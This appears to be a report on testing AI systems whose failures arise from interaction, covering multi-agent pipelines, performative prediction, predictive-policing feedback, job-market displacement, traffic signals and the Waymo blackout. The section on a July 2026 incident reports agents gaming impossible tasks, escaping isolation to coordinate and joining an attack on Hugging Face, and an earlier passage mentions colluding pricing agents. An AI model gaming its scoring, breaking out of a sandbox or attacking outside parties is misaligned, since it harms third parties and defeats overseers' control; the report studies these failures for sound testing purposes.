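Some group failures are predictable from tests of single agents. If five agents work one after another, each makes a mistake in 5% of cases, and nobody corrects the mistakes, the final result will be right about 77% of the time (0.95⁵). The result is harder to predict when agents are supposed to correct each other. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak in which one agent made a plan, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A critic that does well on a test with obvious mistakes may do much worse when the mistake is in a plan that the other agents have already accepted.

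Voting among agents, like voting among separately written programs, helps little if the voters make the same mistakes. Discussion before the vote can make shared mistakes more likely, because language models tend to move towards the majority opinion even when it is wrong. Reid and colleagues suggest hiding the agents' answers from each other until all have answered. This removes the pressure to agree, but it doesn't help if the agents share a blind spot from their training.

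*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the risks into three classes. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but fail to work together, as in the flight booking. In conflict, agents with different goals harm each other or third parties, as when two companies' agents compete for a scarce resource. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should not, as when pricing agents keep prices high.

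Tests of single agents are especially unlikely to reveal collusion. A seller's agent that keeps its price high while its competitors cut theirs loses customers, so its designers may see nothing dangerous in the test. Darius and colleagues describe an imagined electricity market in which trading agents collude without an explicit agreement, and another pattern in which they follow each other and make prices swing. These scenarios help designers think of interactions to test, but they are not experiments and give no estimate of how often such failures would occur.

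Reid and colleagues conclude that individually safe agents do not necessarily form a safe system. The flight booking is already a small example, so it is hard to dispute that this can happen. It is less certain how often it does. When they consulted companies in mid-2026, few were deliberately connecting agents with one another, except in programming tools. Most of the agents that served customers had narrow tasks and passed work along in fixed stages, which leaves few opportunities for surprises.

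Some companies may have multi-agent systems they did not plan. Two employees' assistants can edit the same document or calendar, and customers can send their own agents to a chatbot that its designers tested only with people. No one chose these combinations of agents, so probably no one has tested them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several of its models on hacking tasks, using tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated afterwards. They reported that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra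 and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Many of the agents had received tasks that the task developers had unintentionally made impossible. These agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and the attack seems to have grown out of their efforts to learn how the scoring worked. They divided the work, and some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks but gave the others information. The investigators found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

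The incident is not a clear case of safe components forming an unsafe system. Many agents with impossible tasks had started looking for ways to cheat before they met any other agents. Testing a single agent on an impossible task could have revealed this, but not how the agents would divide up the work or that hundreds of them would join an attack they recognised as outside their tasks.

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. A small part of the agents' activity was missing from the data. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the investigators describe as often unreliable. The overall picture is probably sound, but the numbers are approximate.

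This required only a few factors to coincide, including impossible tasks, models that kept trying, many agents running at once and a way for them to communicate. That is within NIST's limit of six. But a tester who believed the agents were isolated would have had no reason to include communication as a factor, so combinatorial testing would not have found the problem.

### Testing the whole system in a sandbox

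Testers can try to find failures that arise only when agents interact by running the agents together. Reid and colleagues recommend doing this in a sandbox, a controlled environment that keeps the agents' actions from affecting the outside world. It should contain all the agents the organisation will use, connected as they will be in deployment, and should run long enough for problems to develop. Testers can begin with a few agents and a small range of permitted actions, then add more. They can also deliberately introduce faults, such as a delayed reply or a corrupted message, to see whether the other agents contain the damage or spread it.

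Sandbox tests would probably catch the flight-booking error. The system needs only two agents, and the failure would occur whenever a traveller didn't match the booking agent's assumptions, so a few dozen requests from different kinds of employee would reveal it. For small systems with fixed participants, sandbox tests largely make up for the limits of testing components separately.

Larger groups are harder to test. The 1,200 agents that communicated in July could form 719,400 pairs. Many of the agents were copies of the same model, but copies behave differently once they have different tasks and have read different messages, so testing a few kinds of pair would not be enough. During the incident, one agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments that agents gave each other. A group of ten copies in a test might never produce such a coordinator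 or need one.

Agents' behaviour also has a random element, so one successful run proves little. By the rule of three, testers need 300 runs without a failure to be confident that fewer than 1% of runs will fail. That is feasible if a run lasts a minute. The agents' activity in July went on for about five days, and 300 consecutive runs of that length would take about four years. Testers could do many runs at once, but somebody would have to examine the results. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI model access to investigate one incident.

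A sandbox has to be realistic and closed. If agents will use the internet in their work, a sandbox without it leaves out some of the interactions that matter. If testers connect the sandbox to real services, a failure in the test can harm people outside. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, even though the test environment was supposed to isolate them.

Testing may also change the behaviour that testers see. The agents in July were trying to influence a score, and a claims office gives its agents no such score. But offices do receive impossible tasks, such as a claim that requires a document the claimant has never had. It would be reasonable to test how a group of agents handles those tasks, whatever one thinks about the rest of the incident.

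Reid and colleagues accept most of these difficulties and add that agents adapt to one another, so a system may behave differently after months of use. They describe a wide gap between what pre-release tests cover and what happens after release. Whole-system tests are still the best way to find frequent failures among agents the organisation controls. They provide much weaker evidence about rare failures or someone else's agents, which is one reason to release such systems in stages and keep monitoring them.

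Designers can also make the system easier to test by limiting how its agents interact. Suppose two agents can exchange only a form with ten fields, each with four possible values. There are over a million ways to fill it in, but NIST's 151 tests would cover every combination of values in any three fields. Testers would again have a complete list of factors for that channel, and officials could work out the right response to 151 forms in a few weeks. The agents may still affect each other through other channels, such as a shared folder, so designers also have to find those channels and either close or test them.

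## When people and institutions respond to the AI

Designers can restrict what AI agents send each other, but they have much less control over how people respond to an AI's decisions. Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans to predict which applicants will default, then uses the predictions to set interest rates. Past borrowers never faced those rates, so testing the model on their records cannot show how new borrowers will react to them.

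### Four kinds of drift

Engineers often call any change over time in a model's data "drift". At the bank, the word could refer to four different changes.

| Kind of drift | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Change that would have happened anyway | Borrowers lose their jobs in a recession | Ability to repay |
| Change caused by acting on predictions | The bank charges high-risk applicants more interest, which pushes some of them into default | Ability to repay |
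| Deliberate evasion | Applicants close credit cards because the model counts them as a risk | The recorded features, but not the ability to repay |
| Change in the data that get recorded | The bank turns more people away and never learns whether they would have repaid | Only the records |

A prediction is performative if it changes the outcome it predicts because people act on it. For example, a bank that predicts a borrower will default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. This example comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), which founded this area of machine learning. Its mathematics also covers deliberate evasion, where people change their data to influence the prediction. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), other models of evasion start from what people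 gain by changing their data, whereas performative prediction assumes only that the data change smoothly with the model.

Suppose the bank's default rate rises from 5% to 8% in the year after it introduces the model. If a recession caused the increase, retraining the model on recent loans should help. If the bank's own high interest rates caused it, retraining will make the predictions more accurate, but it may also lead the bank to raise rates again. If applicants are closing credit cards to look safer, the model should rely less on how many cards applicants have. And if the records leave out rejected applicants, the bank can learn about them only by lending to some of them.

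Comparing the bank with a similar one that doesn't use the model can help separate these causes. If the second bank's default rate rose from 5% to 7%, the economy probably explains about two of the three percentage points. But the comparison fails if people the first bank rejected then borrowed from the second.

### Whether a public prediction can come true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied by showing that a public forecast can still be correct if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast (described in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2023 survey, *Performative Prediction*).

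Suppose a clinic publishes a predicted waiting time every morning. If it predicts no wait, so many patients come that they wait 60 minutes. Each minute in the forecast keeps some patients away and shortens the real wait by half a minute. If the forecast is ŷ, the real wait is:

y = 60 − 0.5ŷ

A forecast of 60 minutes is wrong because patients then wait only 30, but a forecast of 40 minutes produces a wait of 40. When the forecast is zero, the real wait is longer than forecast, and when the forecast is 60 minutes, it is shorter. If the real wait changes without jumps as the forecast rises, some forecast in between must equal the wait it produces.

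If the outcome changes abruptly when the forecast crosses some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the clinic warns patients only when it predicts a wait of more than 30 minutes, and the wait is 10 minutes if it warns them and 60 if it doesn't. Any forecast of 30 minutes or less is then too low, and any higher forecast is too high. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which a retrained model alternates forever between two wrong predictions.

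The clinic's forecast is partly self-negating, since predicting a long wait makes the wait shorter. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) gives the example of a navigation system that predicts congestion, which then disappears because drivers take other routes. The bank's prediction is self-fulfilling, because predicting a default makes one more likely.

### Error before and after release

Even when a correct public prediction exists, data from before the release may not reveal it. Suppose a video platform wants to predict how many thousand views a new video will get. Without promotion, the average is 10. The platform promotes videos in proportion to their predicted views, so if it predicts θ, the average becomes:

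10 + εθ

Here ε is the number of extra views that each predicted view causes. The old data have a mean of 10, so the platform predicts 10. If ε is 0.5, promotion raises the real mean to 15. The platform retrains its model on the new data and predicts 15, which raises the mean to 17.5. The table continues this process and compares it with the case where ε is 1.2.

| | Prediction (ε = 0.5) | Actual mean (ε = 0.5) | Prediction (ε = 1.2) | Actual mean (ε = 1.2) |
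|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 15 | 10 | 22 |
| First retraining | 15 | 17.5 | 22 | 36.4 |
| Second retraining | 17.5 | 18.75 | 36.4 | 53.7 |
| Third retraining | 18.75 | 19.4 | 53.7 | 74.4 |
| After many more | 20 | 20 | No limit | No limit |

When ε is 0.5, the predictions settle at 10/(1 − ε), or 20. When ε is 1 or more, they keep growing. The formula would stop describing a real platform long before the platform ran out of viewers.

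The error also rises at release. If the standard deviation of views is 2, a prediction of 10 has a mean squared error of 4 on the old data, which is the lowest possible. After release, the prediction is 5 below the mean, so the error is 5² + 4 = 29. The earlier figure of 4 was correct, but only for the distribution of views before release.

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from releasing a model with parameters θ. The model's error after release, which they call its performative risk, is the average loss on that distribution:

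PR(θ) = E<sub>Z∼D(θ)</sub> ℓ(Z; θ)

Here ℓ is the loss on a single case Z, such as the squared error on one video. Since θ appears twice, changing the model changes both the predictions and the cases.

### When retraining settles down

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it has produced gives the same model again. In the video example, the stable prediction is 20. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if:

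ε < γ/β

In general, ε is the most the distribution of cases can move when the parameters change by one unit. γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around the best parameters, and β measures how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. So people's response has to be weak compared with how firmly the data determine the best model. In the video example, which uses squared error, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be below 1.

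Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With an ε of 0.5, the platform's prediction comes within 1 of its final value after four retrainings. With an ε of 0.9, the final value is 100, and coming within 1 of it takes 43 retrainings. At one retraining a month, that is over three and a half years, during which other things would surely change. The proof also assumes that releasing the same model always produces the same data, which is doubtful if people take time to learn how the model works.

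When ε is too large, retraining can fail to converge, but a slower method sometimes works. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a form of retraining that prevents large jumps between successive models. Suppose each minute in the clinic's forecast shortens the wait by 1.2 minutes, though never below zero. If the clinic always predicts the last wait it observed, its forecasts alternate between 60 and 0. If it moves only halfway towards the last wait, it predicts 60, 30, 27 and 27.3, and soon settles near the correct forecast. This works because the clinic had been overcorrecting. The video platform's predictions, with an ε of 1.2, would still grow without limit, only more slowly.

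A stable model can also be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because no other model looks better on the data they produce. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest possible error after release. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, if the loss meets certain conditions, stable models are close to optimal ones when people respond only weakly to the model.

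Even the model with the lowest error after release can harm people. Suppose half of a university's students have strong school results and a 70% chance of graduating, while the other half have weak results and a 30% chance. The university tells students their predicted chances, which encourages some and discourages others. For every 10 points that a prediction is above or below 50%, the student's real chance moves 2.5 points in the same direction.

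| | Predicted chances | Real chances | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 76.7% and 23.3% | 76.7% and 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Model with the lowest error | 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% | 0.170 |

These numbers follow from a coin-tossing example in Perdomo's paper. The second model exaggerates, but it has a lower error because its predictions make the students' futures more certain, partly by reducing the weaker students' graduation chances from 30% to 20%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, and they contrast it with learning, which improves predictions without changing the people. A university that chose its model by accuracy after release would choose the one that did more harm to weaker students.

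### How records confirm earlier choices

Records can become misleading even if the world stays the same. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues show this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) with an urn in which each ball represents a recorded crime, red for area A and black for area B. Each day a police officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the matching area. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour. An area with more records therefore gets more visits, which lead to more records. The same could happen to food or tax inspectors who go where earlier inspections found problems.

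If the two areas have equal crime rates, the officer never finds this out. The share of her visits to each area settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls. With six red balls and four black ones, area A gets 60% of visits on average in the long run.

If the chance of discovering a crime is 10% in area A and 11% in area B, the share of visits to B eventually approaches 100%, whereas visits in proportion to crime would give B only about 52%. But this can take an extremely long time. If there are ten balls of each colour at the start and both numbers grow at their average rates, the officer would have to discover over 300 billion crimes before B got 90% of her visits. The feedback is much faster if the crime rates differ more, or if old records disappear so that each new one has more influence.

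Ensign and colleagues also ran simulations with drug crime data from the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The officer should have made 56.7% of her visits to the busier area, but over 1,000 days the simulations converged on sending her only there. When they simulated PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other cities used, its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level.

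Information from other sources weakens the feedback considerably. If crimes residents report count as much as those the officer discovers, the urn model's formula gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of visits, close to the correct 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues emphasise that some error remains. But the formula also assumes that residents report crimes at the true rate in every area, and the researchers cite considerable evidence that residents don't.

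They also propose a correction that uses only the officer's discoveries. Suppose both areas have a 10% crime rate, and she makes 900 visits to A and 100 to B. She discovers about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. If she discards 90% of the records from A and 10% from B, she keeps about nine from each. In the simulations, this correction brought the allocations close to the true crime rates, even for PredPol.

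The urn model leaves out the possibility that police visits deter crime. If they do, officers will find less crime in the areas they visit often, which counteracts the feedback. The model shows that the feedback can make an agency's records misleading, but the agency needs its own data to find out how misleading they are.

### Why a randomised pilot can mislead

A pilot includes some of the responses to the AI that earlier tests leave out, and random assignment makes the groups in it comparable. But its results can still be wrong because of interference, where treating one person affects the outcomes of others.

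Suppose 200 people are competing for 100 jobs, and an AI that helps with applications has no effect on the number of jobs. In a pilot, a random half of the applicants use it. They get 60 of the jobs, and the others get 40, so the AI appears to raise a person's chance of getting a job by 20 percentage points. If all 200 people used it, they would still get only 100 jobs, so the average benefit would be zero.

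Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, studied this problem in a trial of intensive job counselling in France. The job seekers were graduates with at least two years of higher education who had been looking for stable work for at least six months. Their counsellors were people from private agencies, but an AI that recommends vacancies could have similar effects.

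The researchers grouped 235 local job markets into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered counselling: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which eligible job seekers in each area would receive the offer. This gave them untreated people both in areas where others received offers and in areas where nobody did.

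After eight months, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than people in the same areas who were not offered it. But those not offered it were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than people in areas with no counselling, so people offered counselling were only about 0.4 points more likely to have one than people in areas with none. A trial that randomised people only within areas would have given an estimate of 2.5 points.

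Crépon and colleagues call their evidence of displacement in the full sample "mixed". The loss of 2.1 points was significant only at the 10% level, and a similar estimate for long fixed-term contracts was not significant. The loss also did not detectably increase with the share of people offered counselling, although the trial may have been too small to show this. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials on poverty, states more firmly in a summary that counselling caused displacement. It reports that the loss was 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets and that the gains for people offered counselling had disappeared after 12 months.

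Other studies show that displacement is not inevitable. Crépon and colleagues cite an evaluation of a British programme for young unemployed people that found no significant effect on people nearby who were not in the programme, and a study of an online job market that found little displacement. If firms create new jobs when they can find workers more easily, one person can find work without taking a job from someone else.

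Interference can also hide benefits. If pupils who use an AI tutor explain what they have learned to classmates who don't use it, both groups improve, and the difference between them understates the tutor's effect. In other cases everyone is worse off, as in Braess's paradox, where a new road slows all drivers down.

Researchers can estimate these effects by varying the share of people treated. In the invented job market, comparing areas where everyone uses the AI with areas where nobody does would correctly show no benefit. But such trials need many separate areas. The French trial had only 47 areas with full coverage and 47 with none, and adding job seekers in those areas would not have created more independent markets. A national tax office usually has only one set of rules and one population of taxpayers, who talk to each other. Some organisations can instead run a switchback trial, which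 alternates between two systems, but this works poorly when people respond slowly.

### Measuring the response to a real system

Some responses are too weak to matter much. A post office that uses AI to read addresses has little reason to expect people to change their handwriting. If the video platform's ε were 0.05, the mean after release would be 10.5 and the stable prediction about 10.53. The original estimate of 10 would be wrong by only about 5%, and one retraining would remove most of the error.

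Other responses make the system more stable. When the clinic predicts a long wait, patients with minor complaints may come on a quieter day, which spreads the work more evenly. The wait is then shorter than predicted, but the clinic works better, so the forecast's error after release is a poor measure of its value.

Sometimes the purpose of a prediction is to prompt a response. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. Suppose a model gives each of 200 students a 30% chance of graduating, the schools help all of them, and 120 graduate. The help may have worked, or the model may have been too pessimistic. If the schools can help only 100 students, they can choose them by lottery and compare the two groups. If 60 of the helped students and 30 of the others graduate, the model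 was about right and the help probably worked. If 60 graduate in each group, the model was too pessimistic and the help made no visible difference. The comparison could still mislead if teachers took time away from the other students to provide the help.

The prediction may also affect students, for example by discouraging those who get a low score. This is hard to measure if students with the same records always get the same score, because nobody can see how they would have done with a different one. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats the release of a model as a causal intervention and allows for randomness in its predictions. Small random changes to the scores would let researchers compare similar students who got different scores, though some students would get less accurate scores than the school could have given them.

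Much of the research on performative prediction relies on theory and simulation. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining with real credit data, but they used a formula to decide how applicants would change their features. The Oakland study combined real crime data with simulated patrols. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of house price predictions that influence prices and then become part of the data for later predictions. This loop is plausible, but knowing that it can exist isn't enough to estimate how strongly predictions affect prices (ε).

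A company can estimate its influence on users by experiment. *Performative Power* (2022) defines a firm's power over its users as the largest average change it could cause in their data with any available action. Measuring the effect of one action gives a lower bound on this power. If a bank raises interest by one point for a random group of borrowers and their default rate rises by half a point, its power to affect defaults is at least that large. If the default rate doesn't change, the bank still doesn't know what an increase of five points would do.

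## Traffic control: signals, route guidance and driverless fleets

Drivers respond to a traffic light or a suggested route within minutes, so a city can quickly see some kinds of effects that would take a bank years to see. But the results also depend on how many drivers receive the same advice and how many cars run the same software, so a small trial can miss effects that appear only at larger scale.

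### Self-organising traffic lights

The most common way to coordinate traffic lights is the green wave, in which each light turns green slightly later than the one before it. If lights are 300 metres apart and cars travel at 15 metres per second, the delay should be 20 seconds. When congestion slows the cars to 10 metres per second, they fall 10 seconds further behind at every light, and after three lights they have missed a 30-second green.

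Engineers can recalculate the delays, but Gershenson and David Rosenblueth point out in *Self-organizing traffic lights at multiple-street intersections* (2018) that finding the best timing for a whole network is intractable. Traffic can also change while a computer is still searching for it.

Gershenson (2008), in *Self-Organizing Traffic Lights*, proposed lights that have no fixed cycle and do not communicate with each other. Each light follows four rules, with time measured in simulation steps:

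1. At every step, the light adds the number of cars approaching or waiting at red to a counter.
2. When the counter reaches a threshold of 41, the light turns green for those cars and the counter returns to zero. A single car has to wait 41 steps, but five cars need only nine.
3. A green light lasts at least 20 steps. Without this rule, heavy traffic would reach the threshold so fast that the lights would switch constantly.
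4. The lights do not switch while a car on the green street is within four car lengths of the junction, which keeps groups of cars together. This protection lapses when more than three cars are approaching, so that a long group cannot hold up the crossing street.

The coordination is an example of weak emergence. A lone car waits long enough for others to join it, and the resulting group, or platoon, triggers the next light sooner, sometimes before reaching it. The gaps between platoons let crossing traffic through. Gershenson found the first version of the method through a programming error, and the rule that protects platoons came from his misunderstanding of a colleague's suggestion.

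He tested the lights on a simulated grid of ten streets by ten, with between 20 and 2,000 cars. The cars drove only east or south, never turned, and reappeared on the opposite side when they left the grid. He compared his rules with four other methods: a green wave, lights that all switched together, lights with random timing, and lights that switched when three cars had stopped at red.

The first two rules alone worked best in light traffic but often caused deadlock in heavy traffic. With all four rules, over a wide range of traffic levels, the lights often reached a state in which no platoon had to stop. But at the highest levels, the crude method of switching all the lights together did best. Gershenson warns that the perfect flow is unrealistic because it depends on cars returning to the grid in the same formation. He ran each method only once at each traffic level, so small differences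 between them may be due to chance.

Gershenson and Rosenblueth later added rules for heavy traffic. If a car is standing just beyond a green light, the light turns red, because more cars would only block the junction. If the exits are blocked in every direction, all the lights turn red until one clears. The researchers compared the result with the best an isolated junction could do. In their model, a junction of two streets can carry at most a quarter of a car per step on each street, so if cars fill half the road space, their average speed cannot exceed half the maximum. The self-organising lights reached or came close to these limits across a wide range of traffic levels.

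Gershenson and Rosenblueth's lights also did better than a green wave, but the two concede that this is to be expected, since their lights have sensors and the green wave has none. The lights that react to three stopped cars are a fairer comparison. In Gershenson's earlier simulation, these lights beat the fixed timings but usually did worse than his own rules.

The claim that self-organising lights halve average waiting times comes from a third simulation, by Cools, Gershenson and D'Hooghe. It used traffic data from an avenue in Brussels and compared the lights with the avenue's green wave. Real data make the traffic levels more credible, but the simulated drivers couldn't react to the new lights as real drivers would. If waiting times on the avenue halved, drivers from parallel streets would probably move to it and cancel part of the gain.

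Gershenson calls his model very abstract and says it would need pilot tests before real use. His grid has no pedestrians, buses, ambulances or broken sensors. Under his rules, a sensor that always reports zero cars would leave a street at red forever, because the street's counter would never reach the threshold. Engineers can prevent this with a maximum waiting time, but only if they anticipate that a sensor could fail this way.

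### Signals that learn

Engineers can let a program learn the rules instead of writing them. In reinforcement learning, the program tries different timings in a simulator and receives a reward, such as a point for each car that gets through the junction. After millions of simulated steps, it has a policy that chooses the next green light based on the queues. The policy can use more information than Gershenson's counter, including turning traffic and the time of day.

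The policy also learns the simulator's mistakes. If queuing cars in the simulator set off two seconds apart, the policy learns to give ten waiting cars 20 seconds of green. If the gap on the real street is 2.5 seconds, only eight cars get through. Two are left over each cycle, so after 15 cycles 30 extra cars are waiting. Gershenson's lights would count these cars and switch sooner. A learned policy may also correct itself, but if such queues never occurred in training, nobody knows what it will do until they try it.

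Engineers can reduce this gap by varying the simulator's assumptions during training, such as by using gaps from 1.5 to 3 seconds. This prepares the program for differences they have thought of. They can also keep the most dangerous decisions out of the learned policy's control. As with the adaptive lights described earlier, a separate, fixed circuit can prevent crossing streams from getting green lights at the same time, so the remaining errors mostly cause delays.

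Some deployed systems give the software even less control. Google's Green Light estimates traffic patterns from Google Maps data and recommends new signal timings, which city engineers can accept or reject. In 2023 Google reported early results of up to 30% fewer stops. That figure is the best result, so the average must be lower. Fewer stops at one junction may also mean longer queues at the next.

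Signals suit switchback trials because a city can change the timings from day to day and measure journey times across the whole district, but drivers may take weeks to change their routes.

### Braess's paradox

Giving drivers a faster route can make everyone slower. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described this in 1968, and a standard example has 4,000 drivers who travel from the same start to the same destination. They can go through town A or town B:

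- The road from the start to A takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on it. The road from A to the destination always takes 45 minutes.
- The road from the start to B always takes 45 minutes. The road from B to the destination takes T/100 minutes.

The drivers split evenly, because if one route had more traffic, it would be slower and some of its drivers would switch. With 2,000 drivers on each route, everyone takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

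The government then builds a link from A to B so fast that we can treat its travel time as zero. A driver can now use both T/100 roads and avoid both 45-minute ones. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, each T/100 road takes 40 minutes, which is less than 45. So everyone uses the link, and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody can do better by switching alone, since either old route would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes.

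A navigation app can have the same effect as the new road if the link already exists but few people know about it. The table shows what happens as more drivers follow the app's advice to take the link, while the others stay split evenly between the old routes.

| Drivers who take the link | Their trip (minutes) | Everyone else's trip (minutes) | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
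| 400 | 44 | 67 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

A pilot with 400 users would look like a great success, even though the average trip becomes longer than before the app once more than 1,000 people use the link. In the pilot, users would save 23 minutes compared with other drivers and 21 compared with their own earlier trips, and the average over all drivers would fall by 0.3 minutes. At every stage, each driver who follows the advice arrives sooner than if he ignored it. The pilot therefore has the same problem as the job market trial. Measuring the other drivers' trips would give only a partial warning, since they lose just two minutes at first.

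The app could avoid the damage by showing the link to only some drivers. In this example, the average travel time is lowest when 500 people use the link. Those 500 would take 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, so the company would have to hide the fastest route from seven in eight users to save an average of about 20 seconds. It would also lose those users to any competitor that showed the link. Charging a toll on the link or closing it would be easier to enforce.

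The harm depends on the amount of traffic. With 2,000 drivers instead of 4,000, the trip takes 55 minutes without the link and 40 minutes with it. The link helps whenever there are fewer than 3,000 drivers, so a road or route advice that shortens trips on Sunday can lengthen them on Monday morning.

The formulas in the example are much simpler than real roads, and most new roads and most good directions presumably don't make everyone slower. But navigation apps clearly do redirect traffic. In 2018 the town of Leonia in New Jersey closed dozens of side streets to non-residents at rush hour because apps were sending commuters through them. The apps made things worse for people living near the recommended routes, but we can't tell from this case whether the commuters' average journey became longer or shorter. Finding out would require comparing whole districts with and without the advice, which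 is hard because almost every district now has drivers who use the apps.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

A driverless fleet can also pass a small trial and fail at scale. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some also stood still in junctions and traffic lanes, and Waymo suspended its service that evening.

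The cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the person advises the car on the safest action but does not drive it, and the car then usually proceeds. During the blackout, the cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer did not move.

The times below come from a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which issues permits for driverless passenger services, and from the city's response, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

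| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because some of its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car blocks its way |
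| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives the most reports of problem cars |

The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and stopped cars held up at least seven buses or trams, one of them for 41 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

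Waymo's figures are larger but harder to interpret. Between noon and 23:00, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops were unrelated to dark signals, since ordinary congestion can also hold a car for two minutes. But the company has kept the locations and durations confidential, so the city can't distinguish a two-minute stop on a side street from an hour-long one outside a fire station.

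The delay in answering requests also can't explain everything, because the car at the substation was in the way at 14:20, well before the surge that Waymo describes.

### How a backlog grows

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the backlog can appear suddenly. Suppose 20 assistants can each answer one request a minute. On a normal day the fleet sends 10 requests a minute, so half the assistants are free. In a blackout it sends 24, but the assistants can answer only 20, so the number of waiting cars grows by four every minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a new request takes six minutes to reach an assistant.

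If the stopped cars then create confusing traffic, each request might take 75 seconds to answer instead of 60. The assistants could handle only 16 requests a minute, the backlog would grow twice as fast, and after half an hour 240 cars would be waiting for up to 15 minutes each. The legal scholar Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may need to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats every car as independent.

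With half as many cars, the same blackout would produce 12 requests a minute, which the 20 assistants could easily handle. Waymo's account is consistent with this. The company introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and says they worked in smaller outages.

The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that a single car can usually handle a dark signal, but they provide very little evidence about the risk of overloading the assistants. There was only one blackout of this size, and the assistants were overloaded during it. The overload was another common-cause failure, so counting crossings or miles overstates the evidence about that risk.

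### Whether the software or the company failed

Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because the company could not help so many cars at the same time, and said it should have suspended the service as soon as the problems started. In the invented example, stopping new requests after ten minutes instead of thirty would have left 40 cars waiting instead of 120.

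Koopman is right that a better driving program was not the obvious remedy, but the software also affected how much work the assistants had, because it determined when a car asked for help and what it did while it waited. Waymo changed both the software and the operation. It can now inform the whole fleet of an outage, so that cars "don't even need to reach out" at dark signals, as a manager put it in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Staff also get an automatic alert when such requests suddenly increase.

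This should prevent the same backlog in the next blackout, but it removes a human check that Waymo had originally considered worth having. An earthquake would be harder to handle because cars would encounter rubble, closed roads and people in the street. They would send many kinds of request at once, and a message about traffic lights would not resolve them. The cars might also lose their phone connection, as several experts first suspected had happened in December.

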